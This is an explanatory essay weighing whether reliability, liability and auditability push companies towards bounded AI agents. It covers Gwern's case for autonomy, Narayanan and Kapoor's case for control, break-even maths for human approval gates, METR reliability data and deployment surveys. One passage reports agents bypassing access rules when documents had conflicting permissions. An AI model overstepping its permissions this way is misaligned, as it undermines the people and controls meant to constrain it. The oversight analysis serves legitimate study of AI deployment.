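# Reliability, liability and auditability as market forces favouring bounded AI

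## What is a bounded AI system, and why might buyers prefer one?

A bounded AI system works within limits its owner sets in advance. The owner fixes the steps the system may take, the data and accounts it may access, or the actions it may perform, and the system leaves consequential decisions to a person. At the other end of the scale, an autonomous agent plans and carries out many steps using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system, without a person approving each one.

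The choice between them became practical when companies began to connect large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write and answer questions, to ordinary business software. A model on its own returns text. Connected to the right systems, it can also send the email, change the booking or move the money. The company that builds the model is the developer, and the company that uses it in its own business is the deployer. The deployer has to decide how much to let the model do on its own.

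Many people expect competition to push that decision towards autonomy, because a system that does the work saves more labour than one that gives advice. Others expect deployers to pay for AI that is predictable, open to inspection and subject to human approval, because errors, lawsuits and failed inspections cost more than the extra autonomy saves. Both are claims about what buyers want, and either could be true even if no buyer considered the wider dangers of AI.

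### One refund, four ways

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a £40 kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The shop can give its AI system any of four roles.

| The AI's role | What the AI does | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Writes a reply to the customer's message | Looks up the order, decides, corrects the reply, sends it and pays |
| Recommends | Looks up the order and the returns policy, proposes a full refund and shows its grounds | Checks the grounds, decides and pays |
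| Acts after approval | Prepares the payment, the stock correction and the reply, then stops | Accepts or rejects what the AI has prepared |
| Acts alone | Checks the order, pays, corrects the stock and writes to the customer | Sees the case afterwards, if at all |

The stop before payment is an approval gate, a point where the system must wait for a person to accept the next action. An AI that acts after approval already holds the credentials to move money, which an AI that only recommends does not need. So the shop now depends on the gate working, as well as on the employee reviewing each payment carefully.

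In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a simpler distinction between tools and agents. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes the passage at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky wrote that both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then displays the calculation, with the alternatives, for a person to use or ignore, while an agent performs the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user. The distinction has no obvious place for a system that acts once somebody has approved the action, and a good deal of business software could take that form.

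A shop can also give the AI different roles for different cases. It could let the AI pay refunds of up to £50 alone, require approval for those up to £500, and ask only for a recommendation above that. Such a system might act without approval hundreds of times a day and would still be bounded, because the cap holds whatever the model produces. Conversely, a system with an approval step can be close to an autonomous agent in practice if an employee accepts three hundred prepared refunds an hour, which leaves twelve seconds for each.

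### Reliability, liability and auditability

Buyers who prefer bounded systems may be after any of three properties, and it helps to keep them apart.

Reliability is consistent correct behaviour. It differs from accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Suppose two refund systems each get 90 cases in 100 right. One fails whenever the customer paid in a foreign currency, and only then. The other fails in no pattern that anyone can find, and gives a different answer when an employee enters the same message twice. The shop can send every foreign-currency order to a person and let the first system handle the rest. With the second system, it must check every case or accept the losses. The Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, describes a paper on evaluating agents in which the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others suggest that developers measure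 reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged.

Liability concerns who bears the loss when the system pays out £4,000 instead of the £40 it owed. This might be the shop, the developer or an insurer. People settle liability through contracts and, when those fail, through courts, whereas reliability is a feature of the software itself.

Auditability is the ability to reconstruct and explain what the system did. It requires an audit trail, a record that lets an outsider work out what the system did and on what inputs. A bank statement showing that £40 left the account at 10:14 is a poor audit trail. A good one would also include the customer's message, the order, the returns policy in force that day and the version of the model. Even a complete list of inputs and steps may not show why the model produced one answer rather than another, so reconstruction is easier than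 explanation.

A system can be reliable, auditable or covered by clear liability terms without having the other two properties. The shop's AI might get nearly every refund right but record only the payments, leaving the shop with no evidence to show a customer who alleges that the AI rejects people from certain postcodes. It might also log everything in detail and still get one refund in five wrong. A developer might promise to reimburse every mistaken payment made by a system that is neither reliable nor auditable, though it would soon want an audit trail because it would have no other way to tell mistaken payments from invented claims. A shop might also use a reliable, auditable system under a contract that doesn't specify who pays when it fails.

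### The argument that competition favours autonomy

One proposal from the AI safety debate is to confine AI to answering questions and have people approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that this arrangement would be unstable for two reasons, one economic and one about learning.

The economic reason starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a share *s* of a process's total time, then however much the other steps speed up, the whole process can become at most 1/*s* times faster. Gwern gives the example of a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, so speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. In the shop, suppose a refund used to take ten minutes, including two for a final check. If an AI did everything else instantly but a human still did the check, refunds would be at most five times faster.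 As the AI improves, the check takes up nearly all the remaining time, and the temptation to drop it grows.

The overseer may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer help, players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, victories came increasingly from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People who rarely overrule a system lose the skill to do so. They can also judge only what the system shows them, and a recommendation to refund a kettle might leave out that the same customer has claimed for five broken kettles this year. Finally, people want the result and accept advice only as a substitute, so a customer who asks for £40 back wants the money and has no use for a recommendation to refund it.

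Gwern gives the learning argument more weight. A program that can act can also choose what to learn from. It can request the most informative example, spend longer on hard inputs, or try something and observe the result. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent will do at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when acting does harm. The agent can do anything the tool can, because it can always restrict itself to giving advice.

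That proviso about data matters a lot to a business buyer, because a refund agent learns when not to pay by making mistakes with the shop's money, whereas AlphaGo could lose any number of games against itself harmlessly. Much of Gwern's evidence also concerns choices inside the computation, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to keep calculating. A shop can buy a system that makes all of those choices and still require approval before it issues a payment. The learning argument is therefore strong against an AI that may never choose anything, but much weaker against one that chooses freely and needs approval before it spends money.

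Gwern allows for exceptions. Regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there", and agents should win unless they are considerably worse. Some people who also think the market favours agents would much rather it didn't. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of advanced AI, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, says AI laboratories make their systems act on their own because it makes business sense and users want it.

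### The argument that costly errors favour control

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose large effects took decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting them, and they expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Complex models are hard to test under every condition in which they will be used, so cautious organisations stay with simple ones.

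Narayanan and Kapoor also have a reply to the learning argument, although they do not address it to Gwern. A game-playing program can improve through millions of trials in a few hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by collecting data from trials, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand on the one before. They call the result a capability-reliability gap. They think it has been a major barrier to useful agents even for modest jobs such as booking travel, where a mistake is far less serious than a crash but still too expensive to learn from by trial and error.

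They therefore predict that handing over larger tasks from end to end will be "an ever-present temptation", but that the resulting loss of control will limit this, since "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect market forces to provide most of the restraint and regulation to add to it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that requiring a person to approve every action loses most of the benefit of automation, and that either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor takes the business. Gwern would agree. Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend less burdensome controls, most of them from older branches of engineering. For the kettle shop, these might include an account that can only issue refunds (security engineers call this least privilege), a circuit breaker that halts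 all payments if the hourly total passes a threshold, a one-day delay on payments so that an employee can cancel them, periodic audits, and a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gwern's essay shows at most that an AI confined to advice will lose ground, while Narayanan and Kapoor defend AI that acts within limits, and both claims could hold in the same market.

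The weak point in the argument for control is that it relies on losses falling on whoever caused them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, listing industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, in which companies competed by cutting safety because other people paid for the accidents, until regulation made the companies pay. They also contrast transport, where people can usually trace harm to a faulty product, with social media, where the research on harm is still in dispute. If the shop cannot audit its system well enough to find out that it underpays one group of customers, or if those customers cannot hold it liable, the errors cost the shop nothing and it has no commercial reason to limit the system. The argument also covers only organisations that adopt AI to run their business. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can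 do harm without any slow process of organisational adoption.

### Whether either side has moved

Gwern has kept the thesis and added notes that mostly support it. One concerns GPT-3 and GPT-4, which OpenAI trained partly on human ratings of their answers. Fluent but wrong text easily fooled the raters, which bears directly on how much a human check is worth. Another note describes how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Gwern takes this as a sign that a tool may contain an agent. It also suggests, though Gwern does not draw this conclusion, that a system can learn a great deal without acting in the world, which is in tension with the claim that agents learn better.

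Narayanan and Kapoor have qualified their position. In September 2025 they wrote, in a guide published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that their account would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on such systems lie in the organisations that use them. By July 2026 the wording was more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research that produces better AI. The concession is modest, because in the same talk he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

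The 2025 essay gave two reasons for slow adoption, the danger of errors and the time organisations take to rearrange themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more emphasis on the second. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and see the speed of human and organisational change as the main bottleneck. That may well be right, but it is no argument for bounded AI. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign the whole floor around them, not because they preferred weaker motors. Of the two reasons, only the danger of errors predicts that buyers will still want limits after they have reorganised.

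Unger and Narayanan's *Steering AI Beyond Automation* comes closest to a claim about what buyers want. It argues for "white box agents", which show users their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work, so that a person can step in partway through. Unger and Narayanan report that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to AI that works alongside people after disappointing attempts at full automation. They favour this approach but acknowledge that it is a minority position.

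### What would count as evidence

Evidence that companies give AI little autonomy today would fit both Gwern's view and Narayanan and Kapoor's. Gwern expects agents to win unless they are considerably worse, which is consistent with a market that keeps unreliable agents under supervision. The two views predict different outcomes once AI becomes more reliable at the same task. If deployers then remove approval gates and widen permissions, and don't reverse those changes after an expensive mistake, that supports Gwern's view. If they keep caps and audit trails on a system that already errs less often than their own staff, and still require approval for any action they could not undo cheaply, that supports the argument for control.

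Prices would be better evidence of what buyers want than statements of intent, since almost any company will say it values oversight. A buyer who pays extra for the version with the audit trail, or accepts a slower service to keep a person in charge of large payments, has shown a preference for oversight. A buyer who leaves a supplier because approvals take too long has shown a preference for speed.

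Two further checks help interpret a human approval gate that remains in place. The first is whether the gate does anything, which can be judged by how often reviewers reject an action and how long they look before accepting one. The second is why the gate is there. Some deployers keep a person in the process because an error would cost them a lot, and others because nobody has yet connected the AI to the payment system. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart until the connection is finished and the deployer has to decide whether to keep paying for the check.

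## When do the costs of error outweigh the gains from autonomy?

Once a deployer has connected its AI to the payment system, it can put a price on an approval gate. Removing the gate saves the cost of the reviews and lets through the errors that reviewers would have caught. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p*, the error rate, meaning the share of cases in which the AI prepares a wrong action
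- *L*, the loss from an error that nobody catches
- *d*, the share of errors that a reviewer catches
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one case, including the delay

Without a review gate, the expected loss per case is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the error rate and *L* is the loss per error. With a gate, the deployer pays *c* to review each case and still loses an average of *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, where *d* is the share of errors that reviewers catch. The gate therefore saves money when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, so the break-even error rate is *c* / (*d* × *L*).

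For example, if a reviewer costs the employer $45 an hour and spends two minutes on each case, *c* is $1.50. If the reviewer catches four out of five errors, *d* is 0.8.

| | Error rate *p* | Loss *L* | Loss the gate prevents per case | Break-even error rate | Does the gate pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 2% | $200 | $3.20 | 0.94% | Yes |
| Same agent, improved | 0.5% | $200 | $0.80 | 0.94% | No |
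| Payments agent | 0.05% | $50,000 | $20 | 0.004% | Yes |

The payments agent makes a tenth as many errors as the improved refund agent, yet its gate prevents 25 times as much loss per case. The gate would stop being worth its cost only if the payments agent erred less than once in about 27,000 payments. So as AI improves, a company can have good reason to remove gates in one department and keep them in another.

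*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same rule for software that reads fields from financial documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field. Its version replaces *d* with the error rate after review, which also counts mistakes that reviewers introduce. Suppose reviewers can edit payments as well as accept or reject them, and they spoil one correct payment in 2,500. For the payments agent above, these new errors would cancel out the ones reviewers catch, so the gate would not reduce losses however large *L* is. Letting reviewers only accept or reject payments mostly avoids this problem.

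The 0.8 is an assumption and may be too high, since participants in the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but consequential errors when they checked an agent's work. A deployer can measure its own *d* by planting known errors among the actions awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

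### How errors build up over many steps

For an agent that works through a long task, *p* depends on the number of steps. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, steps fail independently and nobody corrects errors, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *r* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, the chance of completing every step is about 90% over 10 steps, drops below half at 69 steps and is about 37% over 100.

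A refund agent that takes ten steps and errs in 2% of cases already gets each step right 99.8% of the time. To cut its error rate to 0.5%, it needs to get each step right 99.95% of the time, or 99.995% if the job grows to a hundred steps.

Compounding also affects where to put the gate. In the example, a check after each of the ten steps would cost $15. A single check just before the money moves costs $1.50, but the reviewer then has to notice an error from any earlier step, which probably lowers *d*. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for the oversight cost of a case, which is the extra cost of a human decision multiplied by the number of times the case passes through a step that requires one. A gate on a step that every case repeats five times therefore costs five times as much per case as a gate on a step that happens once.

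Real agents break both assumptions. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of agents operating other software through linked tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of subtasks given one at a time. If failures were independent, about 35% of runs would succeed after 20 linked subtasks, but 72.7% did. Some of that gap comes from the grading, which did not require a long run to pass every intermediate check again, though *APIFlow-Bench* attributes part of it to real competence.

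One error can also lead to others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Much of the other evidence that risk rises after a mistake comes from comparing different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the rise. In the paper's model, survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers from it. A deployer can work on that directly, for instance by having the agent compare the refund with the original payment before it continues.

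When errors spread, the best policy may be to review only some of the actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines *a* as the share of actions the agent takes without review, *h* as the expected harm from an unreviewed action (*p* × *L* in the terms above) and β as the rate at which harm grows as more unreviewed actions build on one another. If β is zero, the deployer should review every action when *h* exceeds the cost of review, *c*, and none otherwise. If β is above zero and *h* is below *c*, the share that minimises total cost is *a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*), provided this lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's example of a low-stakes agent, where *h* is a third of *c*, the deployer should still review about a fifth of the actions.

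### What higher reliability costs in practice

The best-known measurements of how success falls as tasks get longer come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR gives agents software tasks that skilled people have also completed, and fits a curve to the agents' success rate against the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human working time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and defines the 80% horizon in the same way. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the agent can do. METR (2026) has tried to correct the misreading that it is how long the agent can work unattended.

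A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, shrinks when the required rate rises from 50% to 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a gap of almost eleven times. These figures predate a correction that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026).

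In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person 16 hours or more with a 50% success rate. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model at 4 hours on METR's chart for an 80% success rate. The gap may be wider than fourfold, because 16 hours is a lower bound. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person that long, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

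Even 80% reliability is far below the 99.06% at which the refund agent's gate is no longer worth its cost. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar upward trend. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether they will.

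Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human, so each has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. On that assumption, an agent with a 16-hour half-life would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to roughly 14 minutes. A METR-style curve, with a fourfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 10 minutes for the same agent.

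Neither figure is very reliable. Ord has since concluded that failure rates probably fall as a task goes on, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why METR's curve cannot show whether they do. If an agent nearly always fails some tasks early and nearly always completes others, the runs that last longest are mostly on the tasks it can do, so its failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that METR's tasks are about equally hard for AI whether they take humans 2 minutes or 30, and both estimates fall within that range.

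METR's data contain the kind of mixture that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* describes. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, an agent built on the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is fairly good news for a deployer, which can have a person handle the cases that always fail, as with the foreign-currency refunds. But it has to run its own tasks repeatedly to identify them.

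Results from real work are lower. Naam estimates from the companies' data that AI handles research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Within those averages, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. A deployer that used the average in the formula would set the wrong gate for both jobs.

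*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still improving quickly on tasks where software can check the answer, but do worse on tasks that require judgment.

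### Measuring reliability apart from average success

An average success rate does not show whether a gate could be selective. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of general research tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, including refunds. They ran each task five times and scored the consistency of the outcomes from 0, for an agent that succeeds half the time, to 1, for an agent that always succeeds or always fails at the task. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were.

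Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench for every model, although the newest models broke far fewer rules. The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, and another language model judged what counted as a violation, so they are better evidence of a pattern than of any particular error rate.

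Their results on confidence matter most for the cost of review. Suppose the refund agent with a 2% error rate flagged the tenth of its cases in which it was least confident, and these contained four-fifths of its errors. The error rate among flagged cases would be 16%, so each $1.50 review would prevent $25.60 of loss on average. Among the rest it would be about 0.4%, too low to justify a review. After paying for reviews, checking only the flagged cases would save the shop an average of $2.41 per case, compared with $1.70 for checking everything. This works only if low confidence reliably identifies errors. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were generally better at this on τ-bench, but there was no clear improvement on GAIA, where some of the latest models had got worse.

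A more recent test, ShellBench, includes errands with emails, calendars and bills. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays TechCrunch, the top-scoring model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks. In one task, the agents tested recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. About a tenth of the attempts that got the right result still broke a safety requirement, which a deployer counting only finished jobs would miss.

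### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *L* as a known average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. Suppose one refund error in a thousand exposes customers' bank details and costs $500,000, while the others cost $200. The average loss rises to about $700, and at an error rate of 0.5% the gate prevents $2.80 of losses per case and pays for itself. But a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a year would expect that disaster only once in twenty years. Until it happened, the shop's records would put *L* at $200, and the gate would appear to waste money.

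Benchmarks don't fill this gap. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's caveat that very few of its tasks punish mistakes, so its horizons provide information about *p* but almost none about *L*. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

An average also assumes that the deployer can survive a large loss. A $50,000 mistake that a bank can absorb might close a small shop, so it makes sense for the shop to pay more than the formula allows to avoid one. Often it is cheaper to drop the gate and limit *L* instead, with a payment cap, narrower permissions or a preference for reversible actions.

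Many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. A shop that processes 1,000 refunds a day, with a 0.5% error rate and a $200 loss per error, loses an average of $1,000 a day. That average could come from five scattered errors every day, or from 199 days without errors followed by one, after a software update, on which every refund is wrong and the shop loses $200,000.

The two kinds of error need different controls, however. A reviewer who checks one refund in fifty, at $30 a day, would catch fewer than 2% of the scattered errors. On the bad day, the same reviewer would find an error after about 62 refunds on average. If the shop then stopped the agent, it would lose about $12,500 instead of $200,000. Checking a sample works well against shared errors if somebody can halt the agent before the remaining payments go out.

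*L* should also include damage to reputation, which is hard for companies to quantify and depends on the kind of mistake. A customer who receives $40 too much rarely complains, but one whose valid claim the agent refuses may stop buying and may post the exchange online. Two errors involving the same amount of money can therefore have very different values of *L*, so a shop might reasonably let the agent approve refunds alone and have a person check its refusals.

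Delay is part of *c*, so *c* rises as the reviewer nears capacity. The reviewer in the example can handle 30 cases an hour. If cases arrive at random at 24 an hour, standard queueing theory gives an average of about ten minutes from arrival to decision. At 29 an hour, the average is an hour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding staff. The cost of an hour's wait depends on the job. A customer waiting for a refund may not notice it, but a bank's fraud agent has seconds to block a stolen card, so a review gate there could cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

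## How much autonomy do companies give the AI they deploy?

The break-even formula shows when an approval gate is worth its cost, but few companies are likely to have worked it out. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what companies do in practice. The researchers interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and ran an online survey from late July to late October, which drew 306 valid responses. Most respondents did not say what stage their system had reached, so the main results come from the 86 who said it was in full use or in a pilot with a limited group of users.

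### Short runs along fixed routes

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had built agents that follow a fixed sequence of subtasks. An agent for insurance claims, for instance, looks up the patient's cover, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent works out how to do each subtask, but the team chooses the subtasks and their order. Only one team allowed open-ended exploration. Its agent migrates code to newer software versions in an isolated copy of the system, and automatic tests check the result before it goes live.

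Other teams limited what the agent could access or change. Six gave it read-only access, so an agent that investigates a server failure can report the fault and suggest a fix, but an engineer has to make the repair. One team put a layer of restricted commands between the agent and the live system. Another gave the agent the same access rights as the employee using it, and found that agents could bypass the rules when documents had conflicting permissions.

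The survey results point the same way, though fewer people answered each question than the total of 86 suggests, because every question was optional.

| Survey question | People who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for using an agent | 66 | 73% to raise productivity, 12% to reduce risk |
| Steps the agent can run before it needs user input | 60 | 68% ten or fewer, including 47% four or fewer |
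| Methods that give confidence in the agent's output | 31 | 74% human checks, 52% a second AI model as judge |
| Most important area for further development | 29 | 38% technical performance, 17% compliance and user trust, 3% transparency and governance |
| Whether the respondent would choose the agent over the alternative | Not stated | 83% yes |

The 68% figure is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because it covers both agents that stop for approval and agents that simply have short jobs. If an employee asks an agent about parental leave and it answers after three searches, the agent then needs user input only because it has finished, and the employee has approved nothing.

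The 74% has a similar weakness. Respondents could tick as many methods as they liked, and the human ones included crowdsourced ratings and red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. That 23 of 31 people ticked a human method shows that companies still rely on people to judge quality, but not that a person checks each action before it takes effect. The interviews are more informative here, because several teams described engineers or nurses who make the final decision. Two teams had a second model score each answer, sent the low scores to experts and checked a random sample of the rest.

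Pan and colleagues recruited people at an AI agent conference, a meetup and a university retreat, and through social media and their own contacts, so the respondents probably lean towards enthusiasts. The main results also leave out retired systems, so they would not include a company that gave its agent too much freedom and shut it down after an accident. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they are describing successes. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, supported the work with gifts, and most of them sell AI, computing or consulting. Even if the sample were random, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points, because it is based on 60 answers.

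### Reliability, liability or auditability?

Pan and colleagues conclude that worries about reliability push teams towards simple, limited agents. The survey gives this only modest support. It asked people to rank five areas by importance for further development, not why they had limited their agents. The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* gives the full ranking, which is based on only 29 answers. Eleven people put technical performance first, six data and model integrity, six system integration, five compliance and user trust, and one transparency and governance. Technical performance also covers speed, computing cost and the capacity to serve more users, so some of the eleven may not have had reliability in mind.

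Auditability was not a separate category. Tracking which version of a model produced a result fell under data, while explaining decisions and settling who is liable fell under governance. In addition, most respondents were software or machine-learning engineers, who have to fix errors but seldom face legal liability for them.

The interviews explain the limits better. Several teams had experts review the agent's work because they had no adequate tests for it. Other teams saw errors grow as tasks became more complex. Five teams had to connect their agent to older systems whose security and compliance rules restricted what it could do or where they could use it. The insurance team learned of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays to patients' treatment approvals, whereas a team that works on code can run its tests at once. The two cases differ in verification cost, meaning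 what it takes to find out whether a piece of AI work is correct. This difference is probably why the only agent free to explore does work that software can check.

The survey does show clearly why companies use agents. Besides the 73% who wanted higher productivity, 64% wanted to reduce working hours and half wanted to automate routine labour, as Gwern would expect. The 83% who preferred agents don't support the argument for control either, because the question compared agents with older software or human work rather than comparing bounded agents with freer ones. Respondents also answered as if the decision were entirely theirs, which at most companies it isn't.

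People who work further from the code give a different reason for the limits. In G2's *Bounded Autonomy*, based on 303 interviews with business professionals, 54% named risk and liability as the main limit on AI autonomy, 40% named a mixture of risk and capability, and 5% named capability alone. G2 runs a software review site, and it addresses the report to software vendors and sells research to them. The exact numbers deserve little weight because G2 used AI to code the transcripts, the interviews lasted between 4 and 32 minutes, and the report elsewhere gives the share naming risk and liability as 66%.

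In a survey for Caylent, a consultancy that helps companies use Amazon's cloud, the polling firm Censuswide asked 200 senior leaders at large American and Canadian companies who inside their company was blocking AI agents. According to Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production*, 54.5% named security teams, 48% compliance and risk, 34.5% legal and procurement, and 16% engineers.

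Engineers and executives may be describing two parts of the break-even formula. Engineers work on the error rate, so they talk about reliability, and executives answer for the loss, so they talk about liability. Reliability probably matters more, because liability for errors matters less as errors become rarer. In G2's interviews, 93% of respondents had seen AI automation fail. But companies seem to set the strictest limits based on liability. In sensitive work, some 77% of G2's respondents wanted AI only to assist, with a person approving the result, though they trusted it with routine transactions and documents.

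Companies rarely give auditability as a reason to keep human approval, and more often treat it as a condition for removing it. A company has less need to watch an agent work if it can reconstruct what the agent did. In Millares (2026), *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*, 98% of the same 200 leaders said they would let agents change live systems without supervision if the right safeguards were in place, and Caylent lists audit trails among those safeguards.

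### What executives report about their own companies

Executives' estimates of how much freedom their AI has range from almost none to a great deal, in large part because surveys word the question differently. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025, as Pan and colleagues were starting their own survey. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in Fortune that 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes, 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% kept them to supervised or non-core work. The survey's sponsors were Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing. Both benefit if readers conclude that agents are promising but that companies need better systems to run them.

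Caylent's figure is ten times as high, with 59.5% of leaders saying they already run agents autonomously in live business systems. That includes 36% who said their agents work within defined guardrails, which makes those agents bounded at least in their permissions. The other 23.5% said they had deployed agents broadly across engineering and operations, which describes how widely they use agents, not how much autonomy the agents have.

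The same leaders were much more cautious about incidents, when a live system breaks. Only 8.5% wanted an agent to close an incident alone and leave people to review it afterwards, while 30.5% wanted the agent to alert a person, who would decide on the repair, and 23.5% wanted it to attempt a repair that a person could override. These answers are consistent with the 59.5%, since a company can let an agent run tests all night and still want an engineer when the payment system goes down. Caylent recruited only leaders who were already exploring agents, and it earns money from building the safeguards they said they needed.

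Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring other software, surveyed 919 leaders responsible for agents in their companies. Its *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions and 13% of companies rely only on fully autonomous agents. The 69% is an estimate by managers, who may have little idea how carefully their staff check. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a later survey of 3,600 decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne, in which 45% believed that their own people used AI output without checking it for accuracy or suitability.

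Surveys from the last months of 2026 disagree even more. More than half of the 3,600 told Vanson Bourne that their AI acts within set rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes without approval. In the same month, PYMNTS, a publisher that covers payments and commerce, found that 89% of the large American companies it studied used agents, but 78% would limit them to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks, with or without approval. Yet in a survey by SnapLogic, which sells software for connecting business data, 77% said their agents had, or would have, full or extensive access to data and systems, according to TechRadar's *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*.

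Part of the explanation is what counts as AI. Vanson Bourne included robotic process automation, scripts that copy data from one program to another, which many companies ran unattended long before language models. SnapLogic asked about what companies do and what they would do in the same question. The sponsors also share an interest, because consultancies and software firms gain most from customers who want autonomy but feel they lack the controls for it. Nearly all of these surveys describe such customers. The chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy, responded to the Vanson Bourne results by warning of a gap between confidence in AI and reality.

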